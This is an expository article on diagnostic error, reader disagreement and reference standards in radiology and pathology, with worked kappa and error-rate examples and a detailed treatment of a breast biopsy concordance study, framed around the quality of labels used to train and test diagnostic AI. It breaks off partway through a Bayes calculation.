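# Diagnostic error and interobserver variation in subjective specialties, and what they mean for AI labels

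## Diagnostic error, disagreement and reference standards

Some diagnoses follow from a number. For example, a blood glucose level above an agreed limit points to diabetes. Many others depend on a trained person's judgement of an appearance or a history. A radiologist looks at a scan, a pathologist at a slice of tissue under a microscope, and a dermatologist at a mole, while a psychiatrist listens to a patient's account of the past few months. Researchers who study diagnosis call a person who interprets an image, a slide or a case a "reader".

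Specialties that diagnose mainly by judgement are subjective in a limited sense. The disease may be entirely physical, but a person has to interpret the evidence, and two well-trained people can interpret it differently. Developers of diagnostic AI collect these judgements as labels, the recorded answers they use to train a model and then to score it. Mistakes and unsettled questions in the diagnoses can therefore pass into the models.

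Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. Treatment depends partly on whether the baby has "plus disease", which the international classification defines by abnormally wide and twisted vessels at the back of the eye. "Pre-plus disease" covers vessels that look worse than normal but fall short of plus. *Does field of view matter?* (2025) describes normal, pre-plus and plus as a single spectrum, so the boundaries between them are cut-points on a continuum. Experts often disagree about which category a baby belongs in. *SmartPlus* (2025), which presents a computer method for grading these vessels, attributes this mainly to experts using different cut-points.

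In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest radiographs and examined why their answers differed. Some readers overlooked fractures that others saw, but usually accepted them once someone pointed them out. Readers also set different thresholds for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), with one calling faint markings normal and another calling them mild disease. They often agreed that a cloudy patch was present in the lung but disagreed about whether it was infection or fluid. A second look can correct an oversight and a tighter definition can reduce disagreement over thresholds, but an ambiguous patch may need a different kind of scan.

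### Error and discrepancy

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) defines diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A diagnosis is inaccurate if it differs from the patient's true condition or lacks sufficient detail. A timely diagnosis is made without meaningful delay, but the report sets no fixed time limit because some diagnoses reasonably take months and others must be made within minutes. A provisional diagnosis that doctors are still refining is not necessarily an error.

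This definition is based on the result, whereas several earlier ones were based on the process and required that someone had made a mistake or missed an opportunity to reach the right diagnosis sooner. If a patient has misleading symptoms and the doctors do everything properly but still reach the wrong diagnosis, that is an error by the committee's definition but not by the earlier ones. If a radiologist overlooks something on a chest X-ray and the patient's own doctor notices it in time, that is an error only by the earlier definitions. The National Academies call it a near miss. When diagnoses are used as labels, the result matters rather than the process, because a wrong label is just as wrong if the reader was careful. Overdiagnosis, which the National Academies define as the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death, is a separate problem.

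Judging whether a reading is accurate requires knowing the true condition, but often only two differing readings are available. Radiologists call a disagreement between interpretations a discrepancy. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, distinguish this from an error, which is an interpretation that is incorrect by an appropriate reference standard. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argues that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious practitioners and are better described as discrepancies.

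Interobserver variation is disagreement between readers who judge the same case independently, while intraobserver variation is disagreement between one reader's judgements of the same case on two occasions. Brady cites a 2010 study from Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had reported half of the scans themselves. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%, so differences in training or temperament between people cannot fully explain the disagreement.

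If a patient either has a cancer or does not, two readers who disagree about it cannot both be right, but their disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Readers who agree can also both be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes an unusually clear example from dentistry. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. When researchers took dental radiographs of human cadaver jaws and then examined the tissue, a single digital view showed 27% of the lesions that the tissue confirmed. Two dentists looking at such an image may therefore agree that a tooth is healthy when it has a lesion.

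Some disagreements fit neither description, because where a classification leaves the boundary between two grades vague, a case near it may have no settled answer for either reader to miss. Brady, Ó Laoide and colleagues (2012), in *Discrepancy and Error in Radiology*, reserve the word "error" for cases where the correct interpretation is not in dispute, and their test is whether a group of expert observers would have reached a different conclusion. This rule is fair for assigning blame but works less well as a definition of truth, because a biopsy can show that every expert was wrong or give a definite answer in a case that divided them.

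### Reference standards, sensitivity and specificity

To count errors, researchers need a diagnosis that they treat as correct, called the reference standard. Many AI papers call it "ground truth". *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a guideline on what such papers should report, advises against that phrase. It came from meteorology, where it meant direct observation on the ground rather than remote sensing, and it suggests a certainty that a medical label may not have.

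Sensitivity and specificity compare a reader or a model with the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. Suppose that, by the reference standard, 100 people have a disease and 900 do not. A reader who flags 80 of the 100 and clears 810 of the 900 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Neither figure means much without the other. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a general-purpose AI model that reached 95% sensitivity on a set of 120 dental radiographs, but its specificity was 13%, so it also flagged 87% of the healthy cases.

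Errors in the reference affect both measures. The cheapest reference is a single reader's judgement. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined 167 datasets that developers and researchers had used to test AI on eye images. One grader had labelled 17% of the datasets, two graders 26%, and three or more 25%. For the rest, the studies did not report the number of graders.

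Researchers can combine several readers' labels by majority vote or by adjudication, in which the readers discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label. Duggan and colleagues tested both methods by dividing their radiologists into two panels, with three readers from each panel reading every image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no reliability. On cloudy patches in the lung, agreement between the panels was 0.44 for single readers and 0.62 for majority votes. On oedema, voting raised agreement only from 0.23 to 0.30, and two rounds of anonymous written discussion within each panel then raised it to 0.44. Discussion did not help with lung nodules, where agreement was 0.37 after the vote and 0.33 after discussion. On one image of a possible pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, the panels reached opposite answers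 after discussion, so at least one of the final labels was wrong.

A further test, such as a biopsy, an operation or another type of scan, avoids some of these problems because it adds information that the first image lacks. But further tests also make errors. In the cadaver jaws, a three-dimensional X-ray scan revealed 89% of the lesions, far more than the plain radiograph. A pathologist still has to interpret a biopsy. Doctors also order further tests mostly for patients who already look suspicious, so apparently healthy patients often have none.

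The remaining source of labels is the patient's outcome over the following months or years. It does not depend on anyone's opinion of the original image, but it takes a long time to obtain. Two of the dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed took their labels from treatment results three and nine years later. Such labels can test whether a model predicts healing, which is different from whether it detects a lesion in the original image.

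### Measuring agreement with kappa

Researchers without an independent reference often report how well readers agree. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, since two people who guessed at random would also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_c the proportion expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

The numerator is the agreement the readers achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the readers always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. The chance agreement, p_c, is the product of the two readers' proportions of positive calls plus the product of their proportions of negative calls.

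Two hypothetical readers judge 100 cases and disagree on 20, with the disagreements evenly split. The table shows two ways the other 80 cases might fall.

| | Balanced cases | Mostly negative cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both readers positive | 40 | 5 |
| Both readers negative | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first reader positive | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reader positive | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
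| Chance agreement, p_c | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced set, each reader calls 50 cases positive and 50 negative. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In the other set, each reader calls 15 cases positive and 85 negative. Chance agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745, because two readers who call most cases negative will agree most of the time even if their answers are unrelated to the cases. Kappa is 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22.

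The lower figure reflects a real difference in how well the readers agree on positive cases. When one reader calls a case positive, the other agrees 40 times in 50 in the balanced set, but only 5 times in 15 in the mostly negative set. The overall agreement of 80% doesn't show how poorly the readers agree on these cases, which matter most.

Kappa therefore depends on prevalence (how common the condition is among the cases) as well as on the readers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) attributes kappa's value to prevalence and the readers' sensitivity and specificity. For example, if two readers each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the cases are diseased but 0.25 when 5% are. They agree on 82% of cases at both prevalences.

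Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect starting from real readings. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether the animals were fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but nearly all of those were passes, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers balanced the data between passes and failures but kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. So a kappa of 0.4 from a screening clinic and one of 0.6 from a referral hospital do not show that the hospital's readers are more consistent. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider studies comparable only in broad terms. The usual scales, which label one kappa "fair" and another "substantial", do not solve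 this problem, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. They recommend reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately, alongside kappa.

Kappa has two common extensions. Weighted kappa suits ordered grades, and counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between distant grades. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two readers.

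### Labels in training and in testing

A diagnostic model typically learns by repeated correction. The developer gives it an image, the model outputs a probability for each diagnosis, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to the label. After many corrections, the model can label new images in a similar way. The patient's true condition influences this process only through the label. To test the model, the developer runs it on cases kept out of training and counts how often its answers match their labels.

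A reader's error can thus affect both training and testing. Suppose that the readers who label both sets of images habitually miss small lesions. In training, images with such lesions are labelled "healthy", which pushes the model towards ignoring them. In testing, similar images have the same wrong label, so a model that misses the lesions is marked correct, while a model that finds them is given a false positive. The test results therefore hide the harm done in training. Occasional slips, unlike habitual errors, may partly cancel out in training, but in testing each one can still make a right answer look wrong.

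Alkhattab and Bokhary note that people take a model's sensitivity to be the probability that it flags a case given that the patient has the disease. When the label is a human reading of the same image, sensitivity is the probability that the model flags a case given that the human reader did. The two probabilities are equal only if the reader's labels match the disease. In 33 of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, the labels came from a reading of the same image that the model received, and in another the source could not be determined.

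One commercial system in that review had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two people's readings of the same radiographs. In a different study, which used three-dimensional scans read blind by two specialists as the reference, the same family of products had a sensitivity of 47.9%, and clinicians had 65.3%. The first study covered only 20 radiographs, and the two studies also differed in patients and design, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the reference standard. Labels made from the same image the model reads can also understate its ability to find disease, because the model may detect signs that the readers overlook, and the test then counts these as errors. Such labels are adequate for a narrower claim, such as that the model marks the dark areas on a radiograph that a dentist would mark.

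Test labels can also differ between hospitals. If a model scores worse at a second hospital, the slides may be unfamiliar, or that hospital's pathologists may grade cancers differently. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), the plan for a study of AI on prostate biopsies, addresses this by having one experienced pathologist regrade a sample of slides from every site. This separates the two explanations, but it also makes one person's grade boundaries the standard everywhere.

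## Published error rates and why they range from 3% to 30%

Developers who take labels from medical records need to know how often the recorded diagnoses are wrong. *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008) gives a widely repeated estimate of below 5% in radiology, pathology and dermatology, the "perceptual" specialties where diagnosis depends mainly on looking, and 10% to 15% in most other fields. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* (Minué, Bermúdez-Tamayo and colleagues, 2014) repeats the contrast as established, with error rates of 2% to 5% for radiology and pathology and up to 15% for clinical fields such as family medicine.

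The evidence behind these numbers is thin. The higher range matches the view of Arthur Elstein, a cognitive psychologist who spent his career studying how doctors make decisions. *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms for major vascular events* (Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes that range as expert opinion. The lower range is how often a second specialist, rechecking routine scans or slides, finds a serious abnormality the first one missed. Most routine scans and slides are normal, which keeps that figure low.

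Later estimates have widened the range. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite reviewers who found diagnostic errors in 0.4% of 7,926 records of hospital discharges and deaths. A similar review of 1,957 primary care records gave a rate of 2.4%. But when researchers sent standardised patients (people who present a known illness to doctors unaware of the test) to primary care, 13% of the 348 visits involved an error. Americans make roughly 1.3 billion healthcare visits each year, so a rate of 2.4% would mean about 31 million errors, and the expert estimate 100 to 200 million.

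Newman-Toker and colleagues then estimated how often doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of 15 dangerous diseases, using 28 studies covering 91,755 patients. The estimated rate was 2.2% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses, with an average of 9.7% across all the diseases. That average is not directly comparable with the expert estimate of 10% to 15%, because it is a share of the patients who had one of these diseases, whereas the expert estimate is a share of all diagnoses. The rate also depends on the definition of an error. For blood clots in the veins, it was 19.9% if a delay of more than one week counted as an error, but 4.9% if only delays of more than three weeks did.

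### Ways of counting errors

An autopsy is the most independent check, because a pathologist examines the body instead of rereading the evidence that the doctors had. Brady describes a study of 100 patients who died in intensive care at the Mayo Clinic. In 16% of them, the autopsy revealed a major diagnosis that, if known, might have changed treatment and prolonged survival. In another 10%, it revealed a major diagnosis that probably would not have changed treatment. These rates probably overstate error among patients in general, because intensive care patients are much sicker than average and a puzzling death may be more likely to lead to an autopsy. But autopsies also miss errors that patients survived.

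Reviews of medical records tend to understate error. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and nobody corrects it, the notes may look consistent, since the same doctor recorded both the symptoms and the conclusion. Newman-Toker and colleagues add that reviewers often disagree about whether a record shows an error. Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable after learning what it was, which raises the error count.

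Researchers who use standardised patients know the correct diagnosis in advance. These patients usually present common diseases in textbook form, which should make them easier to diagnose than patients in practice. But every one of them presents a disease that the doctor could miss, so the error rate per visit can still be higher than in a clinic where many patients have nothing seriously wrong. Researchers can test image readers in a similar way, using films with an established diagnosis. In one test that Brady lists, five experienced radiologists read a mixture of normal and abnormal radiographs and were right 77% of the time. Five months later, when they were also given the patients' symptoms and history, they were right 80% of the time.

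Malpractice claims can't provide a usable error rate, because most errors never lead to a claim and claims don't include a count of correct diagnoses. They also over-represent severe injuries. Brady cites research showing that the result of a lawsuit depends more on how disabled the patient is than on whether the doctor was negligent. Claims can still indicate which errors do the most harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues used them to choose their 15 diseases, which account for nearly half of the serious harms in misdiagnosis claims, and then took the error rates from other studies.

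For images and slides, the usual method is a second review, which can overcount or undercount errors. If researchers treat the second opinion as correct, every reasonable difference of opinion counts as an error by the first reader. For example, when specialist neuroradiologists reread brain and spine scans that general radiologists had reported, they recorded major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. A reviewer who knows how the patient fared will find still more, as when radiologists reread old mammograms of women who later developed cancer. But a second review misses any error that both readers make, including those the second reader copies from the first. In a US Army medical centre's collection of 1,269 radiology errors, which Brady also describes, 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report.

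### Garland's studies of chest films

Radiologists discovered by accident how much they disagreed. In the 1940s, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis. Researchers X-rayed everyone in one of its institutions with all four, and five expert radiologists and chest specialists read the films independently. The same five readers reread the full-size films two or three months after finishing the first round.

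*Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) reports how five readers interpreted four kinds of film. Of 1,256 full-size films, one reader called 50 positive and another called 100 positive. On a first reading of the full-size films, one of the five missed 22% of those the same reader called positive on a second reading. With the full-size film taken as correct, this reader missed 24% to 30% of the positives on the other three kinds. Most of those misses could therefore have come from the reader's inconsistency rather than the type of film.

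Yerushalmy called the problem "a vicious circle" because the researchers had to know which people were positive to compare the methods, but could learn this only by using one of the methods. Yerushalmy partially solved this with an early majority vote, counting a person as positive if at least three of the five readers said so on the full-size film. This gave 61 positives, and by the same majority rule each of the other methods missed 10% of them. "Positive" here meant only that the film looked suggestive of tuberculosis.

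The San Francisco radiologist L. Henry Garland published a follow-up in 1949 and continued to work on the subject for the next decade. He is most often associated with the findings that experienced radiologists missed 30% of positive chest films, wrongly called 2% of negative films positive, and disagreed with themselves 20% of the time. Later accounts differ. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian et al., 2019) reports an error rate of 33% on positive films, measured against an expert consensus. *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, by the historian Flora Lysen, reports that readers differed from one another in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%.

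The difference between 30% and 33% matters little compared with whether the figure counts missed films or disagreements, and whether it is a share of positive films or of all films. By Yerushalmy's counts, no reader called more than 100 of the 1,256 films positive, so two readers could have disagreed on at most 200 films, or 16%, even if their positive films did not overlap at all. Disagreement on 30% of all films was therefore impossible in that study, and the figure makes sense only as a share of positive films. Because experts decided by consensus which films were positive, Garland's best-known result is a discrepancy rate.

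Lysen describes the alarm that followed. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands repeated the studies, and doctors in south Wales found they could not agree which coal miners' films showed lung disease serious enough for compensation. Yerushalmy showed in 1950 that a second independent reading reduced errors, but few services adopted the practice. Garland reported that radiologists became fully aware of their own fallibility only after taking such a test themselves.

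### Berlin's two rates

Brady cites two error rates from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. Radiologists make errors in 3% to 5% of the examinations they report in daily work, and in about 30% on average in retrospective research. The lower rate comes from checks on ordinary practice. For example, a review of more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists found errors in 3% to 3.5%, and other researchers found errors in 4.4% at six community hospitals. The higher rate comes mostly from research in which every examination contained an abnormality.

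The same radiologist could produce both rates. Suppose that 10% of studies are abnormal, that the radiologist misses 30% of those, and that the radiologist also overcalls 1% of the normal studies, meaning that they are reported as abnormal. Out of 1,000 studies, 100 are abnormal and the radiologist misses 30. The other 900 are normal and the radiologist overcalls 9. That makes 39 errors, or 3.9%. In general,

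total error rate = (share abnormal × miss rate) + (share normal × overcall rate)

The next table keeps the radiologist the same and changes only the mix of studies.

| Share of studies that are abnormal | Missed, per 1,000 | Overcalled, per 1,000 | Total error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 9 | 3.9% |
| 30% | 90 | 7 | 9.7% |
| 50% | 150 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 30% |

Garland made a similar point in 1959, using an example of 100 films, 10 of them positive. A reader who missed three of the positives and overcalled two of the negatives made errors on 5% of all the films but missed 30% of the positive ones.

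The calculation shows that the two rates are compatible, but it does not establish that radiologists miss 30% of abnormalities in daily work. Researchers often choose difficult cases for their studies, which raises the miss rate. In many hospital departments, far more than 10% of scans are probably abnormal, and the table gives a total error rate of 9.7% when 30% are abnormal. If checks in such a department found errors in only 4% of reports, either the radiologists were missing far fewer than 30% of abnormalities or the checks were overlooking many of their misses.

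A low overall error rate can also hide very poor performance. If 4% of studies are abnormal, someone who reports every study as normal has an error rate of 4%.

The total error rate is therefore a poor guide for anyone using routine reports as labels. In the first row of the table, only 3.9% of all labels are wrong, but 30% of the abnormal studies are labelled "normal", and 9 of the 79 studies labelled abnormal (about 11%) are really normal. These errors matter because a model trained to recognise disease learns mostly from the abnormal cases.

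The mix of cases also affects a model's measured error rate. Developers often test models on an enriched test set, which contains a higher proportion of diseased or difficult cases than ordinary practice. A model that is wrong on 12% of such a set is not necessarily worse than radiologists who are wrong on 4% of their daily work. The comparison is fair only if the radiologists read the same cases, or if the researchers reweight the results to match the mix in ordinary practice.

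Better equipment does not seem to have reduced the rates much. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015), a review of error in radiology, concludes that the overall prevalence of radiologists' errors has not changed since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s. Waite and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be no better selected or trained than they were 70 years ago. Another possible reason is that the work has become harder, since a modern CT scan contains hundreds of images, while Garland's readers had one film. The studies also had different mixes of cases, so comparing their rates would not reveal a modest improvement.

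### Second reviews in pathology

Pathology has a similar spread of figures. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* (Evans and Snead, 2024) cites a College of American Pathologists review of 116 studies in which a second pathologist checked a first one's report. The median discrepancy rate was 18.3% overall and 5.9% for major discrepancies. But the reviewers found 81 different definitions of a major or significant discrepancy, so the 5.9% is a median of rates that measured different things and should not be read as the chance that a given biopsy report is seriously wrong.

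Evans and Snead describe two studies of prostate biopsies that show how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. In the first, researchers rechecked 4,192 biopsy samples and changed the diagnostic category of 146, or 3.5%. They upgraded 32 of these to cancer, including 22 that the original pathologist had called benign. In the second, researchers looked for missed lesions in 3,251 patients and found 87 errors, a rate of 2.7%. Only 15 of these errors would definitely have changed the patient's care, a rate of 0.5%. Including another 17 that might have changed it raises the rate to 1%.

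A developer training a model would want to know about all 87, because a missed lesion makes the label wrong even if the patient's treatment would have been the same. A hospital deciding whether its pathology service is safe might care more about the 15. Published rates of "major" error therefore tend to understate the number of wrong labels. The broadest discrepancy rates include differences that may not matter to either of them.

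Checking a model's output can also reveal label errors. Evans and Snead describe a program that screened colon biopsies for abnormalities. When its developers examined the program's most confident false positives, they found that several of the slides were abnormal and had been mislabeled as normal.

### Do perceptual specialties err less?

Berner and Graber's contrast implies that radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists are wrong less than half as often as other doctors. This is plausible. A radiologist has specialist training in reading images and often has a fairly narrow question to answer. Minué and colleagues point out that primary care doctors often see patients with vague symptoms at an early stage of disease, when the range of possible diagnoses is very broad.

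Images and slides also last, so other people can check them years later, while a physical examination leaves only the doctor's notes. Lysen argues that radiology became known for observer error because its errors were easier to measure, not because other doctors were more consistent. This should make radiology's recorded error rate too high relative to other fields, which would strengthen Berner and Graber's case.

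However, the figures don't support the contrast, because they have different denominators. The rate below 5% is a share of all scans or slides, including the many normal ones. Among abnormal studies, the error rate for radiology is about 30%, whereas Newman-Toker and colleagues' average for missing a dangerous disease is 9.7%. Radiologists look worse than other doctors on those figures, which shows that the ranking can reverse when the denominator changes. This comparison isn't fair either, because an abnormality on a scan may be trivial and doctors get more than one chance to notice a dangerous disease.

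The larger problem is how errors are found. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may learn of it when the patient returns with worse symptoms, which are new evidence. A second radiologist who rereads a scan has only the evidence the first one had. If a tumour is too faint for either of them to notice, they agree and the review counts no error. In pathology, the biopsy needle may miss the tumour, and then every pathologist who looks at the slide will correctly report healthy tissue from a patient who has cancer.

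Comparing two readings can greatly understate a radiologist's miss rate. If two radiologists read films from the same 100 patients with lung cancer, each misses 30, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss about 9 of the same cancers. The second radiologist then finds 21 of the first one's misses, and together they find 91 cancers. Judged only by these two readings, the first radiologist missed 21 of 91, or 23%. But faint tumours are hard for everyone to see, so the misses will probably overlap more. If both radiologists miss the same 20 cancers, the second finds only 10 of the first one's misses, and together they find 80. The first radiologist's apparent miss rate is then 10 of 80, or 12.5%, although the true rate is still 30%.

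An independent test can find some of these shared errors. In *The miss rate of lung cancer in chest radiograph interpretation*, Quekel and colleagues (1999) studied 259 patients with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer at a Dutch community hospital. Three radiologists later reviewed the chest films and agreed on which abnormalities were detectable. Brady reports the study's miss rate as 19%, with a median delay in diagnosis of 472 days. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 millimetres, so many were not tiny. The miss rate is several times the error rate in daily practice, mainly because every patient in the study had cancer. It still probably understates how often a chest film fails to reveal lung cancer, because tumours that the three reviewers could not see did not count as misses.

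An error rate below 5%, measured by second reviews, cannot establish that perceptual specialties make fewer errors, though Berner and Graber may be right that they do. A fair test would compare the specialties on patients whose true condition was later established by other means, with a similar proportion of healthy people in each group.

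## Breast biopsies: 115 pathologists compared with an expert panel

About 1.6 million women in the United States have a breast biopsy each year. A pathologist examines thin, stained slices of the tissue and decides where it lies on a scale from harmless to cancerous. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured how often pathologists agree on the diagnosis. In their study, unlike in most second reviews, dozens of pathologists read the same slides without seeing anyone else's diagnosis.

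The study sorted diagnoses into four categories. "Benign without atypia" covers normal tissue and harmless overgrowth. In atypia, some cells look abnormal or grow in abnormal patterns. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancer cells are confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive carcinoma they have spread into the surrounding tissue. Atypia and DCIS both raise a woman's risk of later invasive cancer. Women with atypia usually have more tissue removed and are monitored more closely, while women with DCIS may have surgery, radiotherapy or hormonal treatment.

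The tissue changes gradually along this scale, so pathologists have to impose the boundaries. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes one common form of atypia as low-grade abnormal cells that involve only part of one or two ducts. Telling it apart from a small, low-grade DCIS therefore depends partly on how far the abnormal cells extend.

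### How the pathologists did

Elmore's group drew 240 biopsies at random from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont, deliberately taking more atypia and DCIS than a pathologist would normally see. The final reference diagnoses were 72 benign, 72 atypia, 73 DCIS and 23 invasive. The 115 pathologists came from eight states and all interpreted breast biopsies in their normal work. Each read 60 cases, one slide per case, and knew only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They had no time limit, but received no standard definitions and could not order more slides or consult a colleague.

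This produced 6,900 interpretations, with 27 to 30 pathologists reading each slide. The pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis, set by a panel of three experts, 75.3% of the time. The table shows how they classified the slides in each category. Its last column shows how often the experts' own first readings matched the diagnosis they later agreed on.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Called benign | Called atypia | Called DCIS | Called invasive | Panel members' first readings that matched |
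| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 91% |
| Atypia | 35% | 48% | 17% | under 1% | 80% |
| DCIS | 6% | 7% | 84% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | under 1% | 0% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Pathologists rarely confused invasive cancer with benign tissue. They called invasive cancers benign in only 3 of 663 readings, and benign slides invasive in only 21 of 2,070. Most disagreements with the panel involved atypia. On one atypia slide shown in the study, 13 pathologists agreed with the panel, 9 called it benign and 5 called it DCIS.

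Experience helped a little. Pathologists who interpreted at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who interpreted fewer than five. The pathologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong. They agreed with the panel on 60% of the cases they marked as borderline and 81% of the rest.

### How reliable was the panel?

The three experts were internationally known for research and teaching in breast pathology. They first read all 240 cases independently, and all three agreed on 180 (75%). They then held four full-day meetings to settle the rest. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how they re-examined disputed slides together at a shared microscope until all three accepted one diagnosis.

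Of the experts' 720 first readings, 650 (90.3%) matched the final diagnosis. Comparing this with the 75.3% for the other pathologists favors the experts, because they helped to set the final diagnoses. When two experts outvote the third, two of the three readings automatically count as correct. Assuming that the panel kept its unanimous diagnoses, only 110 of the 180 first readings (61%) on the 60 disputed cases matched the final diagnosis. This is slightly less than the 67% that would have matched if two-to-one votes had settled every disputed case, so the majority did not always prevail.

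Some of these disputes had a right answer. One invasive case was mostly DCIS, with a tiny area where cancer had broken out of the duct. Two of the three experts missed this area at first but agreed it was invasive when the panel met. Many of the atypia disputes look more like differences over what counts as atypia. The panel classified 30% of the cases as atypia, but the other pathologists used that diagnosis for only 19% of their readings and called many more slides benign than the panel did. If carelessness were the only cause, the number of times they missed atypia should have been closer to the number of times they overcalled it.

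Elmore and colleagues checked whether a different reference would change the result. In 17 of the disputed cases, the panel's final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common diagnosis. Using the participants' diagnosis instead, or leaving those cases out, made little difference to the overall agreement. The pathologists' disagreement with each other was therefore not caused by unusual views among the three panel members. But this does not show that the panel was right, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

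A later trial found that pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2017), in *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy*, gave pathologists the same 60 cases again at least nine months later, in a new order and without telling them the cases were repeats. The 49 who used glass slides both times repeated their first diagnosis in 79% of all cases, but in only 59% of atypia cases.

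About 19 months after reading the glass slides, the panel reread every case on digital images and set a second reference. The pathologists' original glass-slide readings agreed with it 82% of the time for benign cases, compared with 87% for the first reference, and 99% of the time for invasive cases, compared with 96%. These readings were the same in both comparisons, so the panel must have moved some cases to a different category.

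### From the test set to ordinary practice

The figure of 75.3% is an average over an enriched test set. It can be recovered from the agreement in each category and that category's approximate share of the cases:

(30% × 87%) + (30% × 48%) + (30% × 84%) + (10% × 96%) = 75.3%

The shares are very different in ordinary practice. In a 2016 follow-up, Elmore's group combined the test results with the mix of diagnoses among American women aged 50 to 59 who had biopsies after screening. The group estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses made from a single slide, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. The panel would consider another 4.6% too severe and 3.2% not severe enough.

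The probabilities behind this estimate, which the 2017 trial reprints in full, imply that about 66% of such biopsies are benign by the panel's standard, 4% are atypia, 6% are DCIS and 24% are invasive. Applying the test set's agreement rates to this mix gives 87.5%, well above 75.3% but still short of 92.3%. The rest of the increase comes from the benign cases. Two-thirds of those in the test set were proliferative, meaning that the cells had overgrown without becoming atypical, and these are less common in practice. The published probabilities imply that pathologists would agree with the panel on about 94% of ordinary benign biopsies, rather than 87%:

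(66% × 94%) + (4% × 48%) + (6% × 84%) + (24% × 96%) = 92%

A patient usually wants to know something else, which is whether an expert panel would confirm the diagnosis she has just received. Answering this requires Bayes' theorem, which reverses a conditional probability. For atypia,

P(panel: atypia | pathologist: atypia) = P(pathologist: atypia | panel: atypia) × P(panel: atypia) / P(pathologist: atypia)

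The next table shows the calculation for 1,000 biopsies, multiplying the number in each category by the share that a pathologist would call atypia.

| Panel's diagnosis | Biopsies per 1,000 | Share called atypia | Number called atypia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign without atypia | 660 | 4.1% | 27 |
| Atypia | 40 | 47.8% | 19 |
| DCIS | 60 | 7.0% | 4 |
| Invasive carcinoma | 240 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 50 |

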